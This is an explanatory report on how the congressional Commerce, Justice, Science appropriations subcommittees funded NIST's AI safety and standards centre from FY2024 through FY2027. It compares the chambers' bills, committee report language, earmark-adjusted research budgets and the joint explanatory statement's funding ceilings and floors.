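# How the House and Senate Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees have funded AI safety work at NIST

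## How do the two subcommittees decide what NIST's AI centre receives?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, has had a small centre for testing advanced AI systems since late 2023. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but the centre kept much of its testing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluates their systems for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, and helps industry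 write voluntary standards. Scale AI recently worked with the centre to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Congress wrote its FY2026 instructions while the centre was still called CAISI, so they use that name.

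Congress funds NIST through the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) bill, one of twelve yearly spending bills. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber has a CJS subcommittee that drafts it. Most of the money goes to other agencies, including the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) reports that the law for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026, which began on 1 October 2025) provided $82.6 billion, including $1.85 billion for NIST. Of that $1.85 billion, $1.25 billion went to Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that pays for research and for the AI centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the centre's allocation at $10 million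 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is under 1 percent of the STRS account and roughly one dollar in every 8,000 in the bill.

### Who leads the subcommittees

Each subcommittee's chair belongs to the majority party in that chamber. The chair usually negotiates with the "ranking member", the senior member from the other party.

| Years | Senate chair | Senate ranking member | House chair | House ranking member |
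|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat, New Hampshire) | Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) | Hal Rogers (Republican, Kentucky) | Matt Cartwright (Democrat, Pennsylvania) |
| 2025–26 | Jerry Moran | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Maryland) | Hal Rogers | Grace Meng (Democrat, New York) |

Shaheen had chaired the Senate subcommittee since 2021 and lost the post when Republicans took the chamber in January 2025. Cartwright lost his re-election race in November 2024, and Meng replaced him as the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee. Rogers has chaired that subcommittee since Republicans took the House in January 2023. He and Meng still held those posts in April 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request for NIST funding addressed to them and the leaders of the full House committee.

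### One year's money, step by step

FY2026 is a convenient year to follow because it went all the way to a law. It began with the president's request, which Congress may ignore. The administration wanted $67.7 billion for the whole CJS bill, 17.9 percent below the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). For NIST it proposed a cut of $325 million, as MeriTalk reported, partly on the ground that the agency's awards had advanced "a radical climate agenda". (For FY2027 the administration went further and requested $854 million for NIST, less than half of what the agency had.)

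Next, the full Appropriations Committee in each chamber divides its total among the twelve subcommittees. Budget staff call each share a 302(b) allocation, after a section of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Because the allocation caps the subcommittee's total spending, more money for NIST means less for other recipients, such as the FBI, federal prisons or space telescopes, unless the full committee enlarges the share.

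The subcommittees then write their bills. The House panel approved its version on 15 July 2025, with $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than the agency had. The full House committee approved it on 10 September by 34 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 17 July by 19 votes to 10, and Moran reported it to the chamber as *S. 2354* (2025). Each bill sets an amount for each account and comes with a report in which the committee tells agencies how it wants the money used. The Senate bill's report is Senate Report 119-44.

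The two chambers seldom pass their own bills and appoint a conference committee to reconcile them any more. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the legislative tracker fedbudgetguy, lists no floor vote on either chamber's own FY2026 bill. Leaders of the two committees and subcommittees informally negotiated a common text and released it on 5 January 2026, packaged with two other spending bills. The House passed the package on 8 January by 397 to 28, the Senate passed it on 15 January by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

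The negotiators publish a joint explanatory statement alongside the agreed text, recording their common instructions to agencies. A conference committee would have issued such a statement, but there was no conference. Spending laws passed this way therefore normally include a clause that gives the negotiators' statement the same effect on the allocation of money as a conference committee's statement. The clause establishes which document agencies should follow, but it does not make every sentence of that document law.

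NIST takes the last step. Under the FY2026 agreement, its director must give Congress a spending plan, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. This plan matters a good deal for a unit as small as CAISI, because NIST uses it to turn a loose instruction into a dollar amount.

Sometimes the talks fail, and Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies funded near the previous year's level. For FY2025, Congress funded agencies this way for the whole year. New proposals tend to go unfunded under a continuing resolution even though no one has voted them down, as happened with the Senate committee's $47.7 million for AI work at NIST.

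### The force of report language

The spending law gives NIST a lump sum for the whole STRS account, which funds the AI centre as one small unit among NIST's laboratories. Appropriators generally let the agency divide such an account and put their wishes in the committee reports and the joint statement rather than in the law. This suits both sides because NIST can move money when a project stalls and the subcommittees can still name their priorities.

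The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting it in the statute, statements in committee reports about how to spend it do not legally bind the agency. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the same subcommittees will write next year's bill and can put a condition in the law if they feel ignored.

The National Science Foundation offers an example of how this pressure works. The joint statement for FY2026 contained an instruction about repealing a 2022 White House memo on free access to federally funded research, but the foundation went on carrying out its public access policies. In its FY2027 report, quoted in COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the House committee said it was "concerned", directed the foundation to pause, and demanded an update within 30 days of the bill becoming law. When its first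 instruction didn't work, the committee responded with a stronger one a year later. CAISI's supporters in Congress would be in much the same position if NIST spent less on the centre than they intended.

The joint statement prevails over both committee reports, but by custom an instruction in either report stands unless the joint statement contradicts it. A chamber can therefore get its way on a point simply because the other chamber did not object, so a comparison of the two has to include their reports as well as their bills.

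### Ceilings, floors and earmarks

Under the FY2026 joint statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. The second figure is a maximum, so NIST could comply by spending $6 million, or nothing. Press accounts tend to miss the distinction between the minimum and the maximum. The Associated Press described $10 million a year as the centre's allocation, which matches the maximum but doesn't show how much the centre received. The $55 million minimum doesn't protect CAISI in particular, since AI research in NIST's other laboratories counts towards it.

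Earmarks distort the larger totals. Members of Congress request this money for named local projects, and it passes through NIST's accounts to a university or a research park. In FY2024 the STRS account was $1.080 billion, including $223 million in earmarks. The full-year stopgap for FY2025 dropped the earmarks, so the account fell by a fifth, but funding for NIST's own research stayed at about $857 million. NIST's construction account lost $80 million of its $168 million in the same way.

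The return of earmarks also accounts for part of the $392 million rise in STRS in FY2026, so the rise overstates the growth in NIST's research. The projects that Strategic Partnerships lists in the NIST agreement include an equipment centre at Kansas State University, a biomedical centre at Hood College in Maryland and a research facility at New Hampshire's Great Bay reserve. Those are the home states of Moran, Van Hollen and Shaheen. A better measure leaves such projects out. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the House's FY2027 figure for NIST research outside community projects at $725 million, close to the $729 million that the president requested for the account.

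### Appropriation and authorization

The two subcommittees handle appropriations, which provide money, normally for one year. An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets its duties. It may name a spending level, but it does not provide the money. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write authorizations for NIST.

CAISI has no authorization of its own and works under NIST's general powers. Congress has funded it anyway, but a commerce secretary can rename or redirect a unit that a predecessor set up without asking Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and no statute specified where in government they had to work.

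A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the centre into law. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, CAISI would depend on the CJS subcommittees for its money every year.

### Why the chambers may differ

The chambers' different voting rules are a reason to expect the two subcommittees to write different bills. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a spending bill, and neither party has held 60 seats in these years. A Senate chair who wants a bill to pass therefore has to write something that part of the minority can accept. A House majority can pass its own bill if it holds together, so a House chair can write a bill that pleases only one party.

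The House committee approved its last two CJS bills nearly along party lines, by votes of 34 to 28 and 32 to 28. The Senate committee approved its bill by 19 to 10 in July 2025. Only 15 of its 29 members are Republicans, so at least four Democrats must have voted for the bill.

The overall totals point the same way, at least for FY2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary gives an allocation of $77.3 billion, which is $670 million below FY2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives $81.1 billion, nearly 5 percent more than the House. Republicans chaired both subcommittees, so party control alone does not explain the gap. In FY2026, too, the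 outcome was close to the Senate's opening position: the Senate committee proposed $83.0 billion and the law provided $82.6 billion. (Those two figures are the Congressional Research Service's. It leaves out certain offsets, so its totals run higher than the committees' own and do not belong in the same comparison.)

The effect on NIST is less certain. A larger allocation gives senators more room, but they can spend it on the census or NASA, and the House panel also rejected the administration's cut to NIST in July 2025. The years before 2025 are even harder to interpret because Democrats led the Senate while Republicans led the House, so a gap between the bills could result from party differences as easily as from the 60-vote rule.

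## What did each chamber propose for the AI Safety Institute while Shaheen led the Senate subcommittee?

The institute was too new to be included in either chamber's first FY2024 bill, since the Commerce Department didn't announce it until November 2023. The Senate committee had finished its draft in July. House Republicans were still revising theirs that autumn, and the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 5893, Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2023) is dated 30 October. Anyone who wanted money for the institute in that year's law had to persuade the people negotiating the final text.

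### The first $10 million

On 5 January 2024, four senators asked Shaheen and Moran for $10 million for the institute, in a letter that the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024) published. The signers were the Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and the Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington. They argued that the institute was a cheap way to keep the American lead in AI. They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in evaluating AI systems and in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST would also set up a joint research centre on testing methods and support a consortium of companies and other organisations.

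The negotiators agreed to the amount but made it a ceiling. A press release from Senate Democrats gives the sum as "up to $10 million" and quotes Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, saying "I fought for this funding" and calling it a down payment. The four letter-writers also claimed some of the credit. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, they praised "$10 million in initial funding", without the words "up to". Ripon Advance, a news site that follows Republican lawmakers, repeated their version when it reported that Biden had signed the package of six spending bills on 9 March 2024.

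Neither announcement mentions Shaheen or Moran, who had received the letter, or anyone in the House. Senators of both parties led the public push, but House Republicans had to accept the result because they led the House's side of the talks.

The $10 million also came out of a shrinking laboratory budget. *NIST Budget Update*, a slide deck by Szakal (2025), gives figures from NIST's budget office that separate earmarks from the agency's own research money. Between FY2023 and FY2024, the STRS account grew from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million, but earmarks rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, so the money for NIST's laboratories fell from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, the rest of its research programme had about $43 million less than the year before.

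Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, described the effects at a House hearing in May 2024. According to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024), she said NIST had frozen hiring and let go students and postdocs who worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards. NIST was meeting the deadlines in Biden's executive order on AI, but Locascio warned that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute.

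### The request for $47.7 million

For FY2025 the Biden administration asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI work at NIST. NIST said the money was for AI research, standards and testing, including investing in the institute and expanding on Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The request made up about two-fifths of the $117.8 million the administration wanted to add to NIST's research budget.

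The $47.7 million was not for the institute alone, though people often mistook it for the institute's own budget. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed a "proposed $50 million for the US AI Safety Institute" in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The White House budget listed $65 million for AI across the whole Commerce Department.

### What the Senate committee wrote

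Shaheen submitted Senate Report 118-198 in July 2024, and the full committee approved the accompanying bill on 25 July with votes from both parties. The report allowed NIST up to the requested level to "advance AI research, standards, testing, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute". That wording appears in the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update*. The senators also praised the creation of the institute, approved of NIST's efforts to gather outside views on its work, and directed the agency to continue them.

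MeriTalk reported that the bill "fully funds" the administration's request for the institute, which overstates what the bill offered. It would have set a much higher ceiling of $47.7 million, but the institute would have shared that money with NIST's other AI work and had no guaranteed minimum. For quantum research, by contrast, the committee told NIST to spend "not less than" the FY2024 amount.

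Still, this was a large change from the year before, and it is the clearest part of Shaheen's record on the institute. In March, negotiators had allowed $10 million to set it up. Four months later, Shaheen's committee again named it in a report, with approval, and accepted the administration's figure in full. The same report encouraged the National Science Foundation to fund research on making AI systems more transparent and easier to interpret.

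### What the House committee wrote

House Report 118-582, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), came out on 11 July, two weeks before the Senate committee's vote. Several passages in its NIST section deal with AI, but none names the institute or gives a dollar figure for AI.

In its main passage, the House committee supported AI research and measurement science "within NIST's core mission objectives" and cited three sections of existing law. Elsewhere it encouraged NIST to study ways of detecting AI-generated audio and to ensure that its screening tools for synthetic DNA guard against pandemic pathogens. It also supported NIST's work where AI and biotechnology overlap and asked for more evaluation, auditing and red-teaming in that area. Those activities are very close to what the institute did, so House appropriators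 evidently wanted some of its work done, regardless of their view of the institute itself.

The committee was probably not against the institute, since it named other NIST work it disliked and did not include the institute. It refused to support NIST's climate centre, greenhouse gas measurements and diversity initiative. It also barred NIST from finishing guidance on "march-in rights", the government's power to license inventions that came out of federally funded research.

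But the committee did offer "up to the request" for quantum science, for a list of cybersecurity activities and for research in "critical and emerging technologies". It made no such offer under the AI heading. Although AI could be considered an emerging technology, the House wording probably did not cover it, because NIST (2024) had presented the $47.7 million to its advisers as a separate item. House appropriators most likely saw the request for AI and passed over it.

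### Taking out the earmarks

The two bills look fairly close on STRS, the account that pays for the institute. The House proposed $1,003 million and the Senate $1,064 million. The House bill cut the account by $77 million from the FY2024 law, though the House committee advertised its figure as a $28 million increase by comparing it with the president's request.

Earmarks hide most of the difference between the chambers. The House report sets aside $245.7 million of the account for members' local projects, which it calls "Scientific and Technical Research Projects". The Senate bill sets aside $99.1 million for such projects. The rest of each chamber's total is for NIST's own research.

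| Millions of dollars | FY2024 law | FY2025 request | FY2025 House | FY2025 Senate | FY2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 | 1,534.8 | 1,157.0 |
| STRS account | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | 1,064.2 | 857.2 |
| Earmarks in STRS | 222.8 | 0 | 245.7 | 99.1 | 0 |
| STRS without earmarks | 857.2 | 975.0 | 757.3 | 965.2 | 857.2 |
| Change from FY2024, without earmarks | – | +13.7% | −11.7% | +12.6% | 0% |
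| Amount named for AI | Up to 10 for the institute | 47.7 increase, institute included | None | Up to 47.7, institute included | None |

On this measure, the gap between the chambers is $208 million, more than three times the gap in the headline figures. The House's $28 million increase over the request becomes a $218 million shortfall because the president requested no earmarks. The Computing Research Association put the Senate's increase at "over 13 percent", using a tally by the American Institute of Physics. The increase is 12.6 percent based on the bill's own numbers, a negligible difference.

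McKenzie and Ambrose (2024) wrote in *House Appropriators Complete FY25 Science Bills* that the same House bill would raise NIST's total budget by 1 percent to $1.17 billion, which is correct if the STRS earmarks are excluded. The House reached that figure by putting $200 million into NIST's buildings, up from $87.8 million in FY2024 excluding earmarks, and cutting research by $100 million. This was a defensible choice because NIST's laboratories in Maryland and Colorado badly needed repairs, but it did nothing for the AI institute, whose main cost was expert staff.

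Under the Senate bill, NIST could have spent the full $47.7 million on AI and still had about $60 million in new research money for other work, whereas the House bill would have meant it had to protect the institute while cutting more than a tenth of its research budget.

### The reasons each side gave

House Republicans talked much more about total spending than about AI. McKenzie and Ambrose reported that at the committee's July meeting, Rogers cited a Congressional Budget Office warning that federal debt would pass $50 trillion within a decade, and said the bill reflected "tough decisions". In its report, the committee described returning agencies to FY2022 spending levels or lower and limiting increases to a few national interests, such as fighting fentanyl and competing with China. According to Axios, House Republicans had planned in May to cut NIST by 6 percent, but the bill cut it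 by 3 percent.

The China argument could also have supported funding for the institute. Young and the other senators had made a version of it in January, and the House committee wrote that NIST's work on new technologies would become more important as China pursued them. Rogers applied the argument mainly to NASA, whose budget the bill would have raised by $304 million from its FY2024 level.

 

House Democrats on the committee objected to cuts in climate research, flat funding for NASA's science and the bans on diversity programmes. In McKenzie and Ambrose's account of the debate, nobody from either party fought over the AI institute.

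The Senate committee had more money to allocate than the House committee. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 limited growth in non-defence spending to 1 percent in FY2025. Patty Murray, the Democrat who chaired the full Senate committee, called that "simply inadequate" and agreed with its senior Republican, Susan Collins, to add $13.5 billion in emergency funds outside the limit. NIST benefited because the Senate bill designated $95 million of its construction money as emergency funding. Some of the gap between the chambers therefore reflects a disagreement over the spending limits, but Shaheen's subcommittee also chose to put part of its larger share into NIST's research.

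Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) applauded the Senate committee on the day of its vote. The group made a fuller case the following January in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), while the final bill was still unsettled. It compared NIST's possible role in AI to the part federal agencies played in the early internet, and warned that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. The Center for AI Policy had wanted more funding than the administration requested.

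### A year on a stopgap

Neither bill became law. The House passed five of its twelve spending bills before the fiscal year began, but not the CJS bill. The Senate took none of its bills to the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. Congress kept agencies open with temporary measures until March 2025, when it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. By then Shaheen had lost the chair, and Trump had revoked the executive order that the $47.7 million would have helped carry out.

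The Senate's AI passage was in a bill that died, so NIST was not instructed to spend the $47.7 million and received no new money for it. (Advocates renewed the request for FY2026 in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter*.) NIST received $857.2 million for research, almost exactly halfway between the two chambers' proposals. The stopgap was much better for the laboratories as a whole than the House bill.

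It is harder to tell whether the FY2024 instruction still applied. A continuing resolution normally carries forward the conditions in the previous year's law, but the negotiators had put the $10 million in their explanatory statement. NIST could reasonably have decided that this guidance still applied or that it had lapsed. The choice made little practical difference because the $10 million was only a ceiling.

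In June 2025 Szakal, then acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, presented a plan to spend $10.0 million of the research budget that year on AI, covering research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards. The figure matches the FY2024 ceiling, but Szakal did not assign it to the institute, which Lutnick had renamed CAISI eight days earlier. By then NIST had about 420 fewer employees, after voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff.

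## What changed when Moran and Van Hollen took over in the Senate?

Moran, who had led the subcommittee before Shaheen, returned to the chair in January 2025, with Van Hollen as the senior Democrat. Their first bill came out six weeks after Lutnick renamed the institute. The administration had previously asked for another $47.7 million for AI work at NIST, but now wanted to cut the STRS account by $149 million, to $709 million.

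In May 2025, a coalition of advocates still asked both chambers for the $47.7 million. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, published the letter to the House. Its footnote cites NIST's most recent request, from March 2024, as the source of the figure, so the coalition was asking a Republican Congress for an amount a Democratic administration had proposed. Neither committee adopted it. The Senate committee offered the centre $6 million and the House committee offered up to $10 million, though the $47.7 million request had covered more than the centre.

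### What each committee wrote about the centre

Moran's report, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), kept the word "safety", which Lutnick had just removed from CAISI's name. Under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", the committee "provides $6,000,000" for the centre "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". It added a separate amount, equal to the FY2024 level, for NIST's existing AI research.

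The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* is looser on CAISI and a little firmer on NIST's other AI work. It would let NIST spend "up to $10,000,000" on expanding its AI work through CAISI, and calls for "no less than the fiscal year 2025 level" for AI research and measurement science. This was still a clear change from 2024, when the committee did not name the institute.

The Senate's flat $6 million for CAISI was arguably worth more to the centre than the larger House figure, which was a ceiling. Section 505 of the Senate bill required an agency to notify the committee 30 days before moving more than $500,000 or 5 percent of a programme's money, whichever was less, to another purpose. NIST would therefore have had to report any diversion above $300,000. Under a ceiling, NIST could set the amount low to begin with, and the committee would have no fixed sum against which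 to measure a diversion.

The committees also wanted somewhat different work. House appropriators put the centre's money under the heading "Evaluation of Chinese and U.S. AI Capabilities" and told NIST to:

- measure what the most advanced Chinese models can do and compare them with American ones
- look for vulnerabilities in advanced models
- estimate the gap between the two countries and likely future Chinese capabilities
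- assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models.

They also wanted a report on the staff and resources NIST would need for this kind of testing, due within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

The Senate committee asked for assessments of Chinese models too, including regular unclassified ones for policymakers. But it gave more space to dangers that any developer's model could pose. It told NIST to prioritise evaluating, auditing and red-teaming capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and to work towards such testing with companies during FY2026.

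The House committee cared about more than China. Elsewhere in its report, it directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and tests for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation", and to highlight the importance of testing before deployment. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The two committees were closer on the substance of the centre's work in 2025 than in 2024.

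### The research budget behind the offers

The two committees were much further apart on the budget the centre depends on. The House committee proposed $1,279.8 million for NIST and the Senate committee $1,604.5 million. Their STRS figures were close, at $980.0 million in the House and $1,006.6 million in the Senate, but the House figure included $271.6 million in earmarks.

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 law | FY2026 request | FY2026 House | FY2026 Senate | FY2026 law |
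|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,156.9 | 833.4 | 1,279.8 | 1,604.5 | 1,847 |
| STRS account | 857.2 | 708.7 | 980.0 | 1,006.6 | 1,250 |
| Earmarks in STRS | 0 | 0 | 271.6 | about 135 (estimate) | 405.3 |
| STRS without earmarks | 857.2 | 708.7 | 708.4 | about 870 (estimate) | about 845 |

Excluding earmarks, the House committee gave NIST's own research $708.4 million, almost exactly what the president requested. It also matched the request for NIST's buildings. The committee rejected the administration's overall cut to NIST, but only by adding local projects and saving the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. NIST's laboratories would still have lost 17 percent of their funding.

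The figure in the Senate column is an estimate because the committee listed its projects individually. The report keeps most of NIST's research programmes at their FY2024 level and adds a few small items, such as $6 million for CAISI and $7 million for carbon dioxide removal, for a total of about $870 million. Subtracting the House's earmarks from the final law's total gives nearly the same figure, if the negotiators combined the two chambers' lists. By this estimate, the Senate committee offered NIST's own research about $160 million more than the House did.

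The Senate was also less generous to NIST than its larger total suggests, because that total included $385.9 million for construction. The committee reserved at least $128 million of this for maintaining and repairing NIST's own facilities, and most or all of the rest was for outside building projects.

### The ten votes against Moran's bill

Ten members of the Senate committee voted against the bill on 17 July, probably for reasons unrelated to NIST. The committee had planned to approve it a week earlier. According to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025), a dispute over the FBI's headquarters delayed the vote and ruined the bipartisan bill's chances of reaching the Senate floor. The administration wanted to move the FBI to another building in Washington and abandon a planned site in Greenbelt, in Van Hollen's state of Maryland.

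If all 15 Republicans supported their chair's bill, the ten opponents were all Democrats. They had little reason to object to NIST's funding, since the bill gave the agency $771 million more than the president requested and $325 million more than the House committee did.

### How the negotiators combined the two texts

Public Law 119-74, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, gave NIST a large increase on paper. The whole CJS bill grew by only 0.2 percent over FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS* (James, 2026), while NIST's total grew by 60 percent, to $1.847 billion.

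Earmarks account for all of the growth in research funding. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, put earmarks for outside projects at $405.3 million of the $1.25 billion in STRS, NIST's research account. That is more than the account's $392 million increase, so funding for NIST's own research fell by about $12 million, or 1.5 percent. The laboratories still received $136 million more than they would have under the House bill.

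The joint explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, combines phrases from both committees' reports:

| Wording in the joint statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| "no less than", for "AI research and measurement science efforts" | House report |
| $55 million as the minimum | Neither report; both referred only to an earlier year's level |
| "up to $10,000,000", to "expand on" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI | House report |
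| "to advance AI research, standards, and testing" | Senate report |

The House therefore supplied the centre's dollar figure and the ceiling, and the Senate supplied its purpose. Shaheen's committee had used nearly the same words as the Senate's phrase in July 2024, before Moran became chairman. Part of that committee's language reached a final agreement eighteen months later, without the $47.7 million that had accompanied it.

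The negotiators' wording gave NIST more freedom than the House wording, under which the centre's money was for evaluating Chinese and American models for national security. It also allows research and standards work that has nothing to do with China. The House committee's detailed instructions probably remained in force, as did the Senate's on catastrophic harm and testing before release, since nothing in the agreed AI wording contradicts them. If so, NIST owed the House committee its 90-day report by 23 April 2026.

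The $10 million is probably part of the $55 million. ARI and its allies read it that way in their April 2026 letter, which describes $55 million for AI research "with $10 million allocated to" CAISI. The statement's wording also suggests this, since "up to $10,000,000 is to expand" reads like the end of a sentence dividing up a larger sum.

| If the $10 million is | Minimum for AI at NIST | Minimum for CAISI | AI money outside CAISI if it gets the full $10 million |
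|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the $55 million | $55 million | $0 | At least $45 million |
| On top of the $55 million | $55 million | $0 | At least $55 million |

The answer matters more to NIST's other AI researchers than to the centre, which has no guaranteed money on either reading. Because the ceiling applies to money used to "expand" NIST's efforts, NIST could argue that it may also pay the centre's existing staff out of the rest of the $55 million. That reading would be better for CAISI, but it stretches the text, and nobody in Congress appears to have endorsed it.

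When ARI welcomed the bill, it wrongly described the funding for AI research and measurement as "up to $55 million." The $55 million is a minimum, and it is the only guarantee in the passage.

The $55 million is also hard to compare with earlier spending. The negotiators called the work "ongoing", which suggests that NIST was already spending roughly this much. But the plan Szakal presented in June 2025 showed only $10.0 million for AI that year. The two figures probably count different activities. If so, the new minimum may have protected existing work without requiring NIST to do more.

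### What the centre received

It is unclear how much of the $10 million went from NIST to CAISI in FY2026. The best evidence would be the spending plan that NIST had to send the appropriators by 9 March 2026, within 45 days of the law's enactment.

The subcommittees had reason to doubt they would get a useful plan. In its July 2025 report, Moran's committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for FY2025, although the law required them. It responded by limiting the agencies' authority to move money between accounts. It also asked for a detailed plan for NIST showing the resources for each of the institute's highest-priority laboratory programmes.

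Here a Republican-led committee disciplined a Republican administration. This is one of the more revealing parts of Moran's record, though the complaint was about three agencies, not AI.

According to Federal Budget IQ, the final agreement also barred agencies from reorganising their activities except as the law allowed, and required them to give 45 days' notice of personnel actions such as layoffs. Those rules give the subcommittees grounds to question the administration if it moves the centre's senior officials to the White House, but probably would not stop an official from leaving NIST for another job.

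### How Moran's and Van Hollen's sides described the result

Both parties on the Senate Appropriations Committee presented the final bill as good for AI but said little about the centre. In its summary, the Republican majority described NIST's $1.85 billion as a way "to maintain U.S. leadership" in fields such as quantum information science and AI. This is a milder form of the argument about competition with China and other rivals.

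The Democrats' account, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, presents the same money as a defeat for Trump's proposal to "slash NIST research and standards work by $150 million". It lists AI second among four research fields, after carbon dioxide removal, and pays much attention to repairs at NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, an obvious concern for Van Hollen. The final bill kept the Senate's $128 million for these repairs, $40 million more than the House committee had offered for all NIST construction.

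These summaries are party documents, so they are weak evidence of what either senator thinks about testing AI systems. Moran's committee report is better evidence because it contains specific instructions to NIST about catastrophic risk. But it also set the centre's expected funding at $6 million, well below the $47.7 million ceiling for AI that Shaheen's committee offered a year earlier. Much of that drop reflects the change of president. Shaheen was accepting the previous administration's request for more AI money, while Moran was writing a bill for an agency that the new one wanted to shrink.

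### The FY2027 bills

On 21 April 2026, 26 organisations wrote to the House appropriators about the next year's funding. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This time ARI and the other signers did not request a specific amount. They asked Congress to "not only maintain these funding levels but increase them" and tied the request to the administration's AI Action Plan.

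The House committee approved its bill three weeks later, on 13 May, by 32 to 28. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1.0 billion for STRS, but $274.6 million of that is for local projects. The remaining $725.4 million, the figure House Appropriations Committee Democrats published, is 14 percent below FY2026.

It is also $4 million less than the president's request for the account. For the second year running, House appropriators advertised a much larger STRS figure than the president's but left NIST's own research with about what he requested. Other science agencies faced similar cuts. *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), from the education researchers' association AERA, reports a proposed 20 percent cut to the National Science Foundation.

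The Senate text of 12 November is harder to compare because the $1.1 billion for NIST in the committee's summary may not cover the same things as the earlier $1.847 billion. Excluding earmarks and outside construction, the FY2026 law gave NIST about $1.18 billion, and the House's FY2027 bill would give it $1.03 billion. If the Senate's figure also excludes those items, the committee is proposing a modest cut, smaller than the House's.

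The $1.1 billion probably excludes those projects. If it included them, the Senate would be offering NIST $200 million less than the House's $1.3 billion, which would be surprising because the Senate committee has $3.8 billion more to spend across the whole bill.

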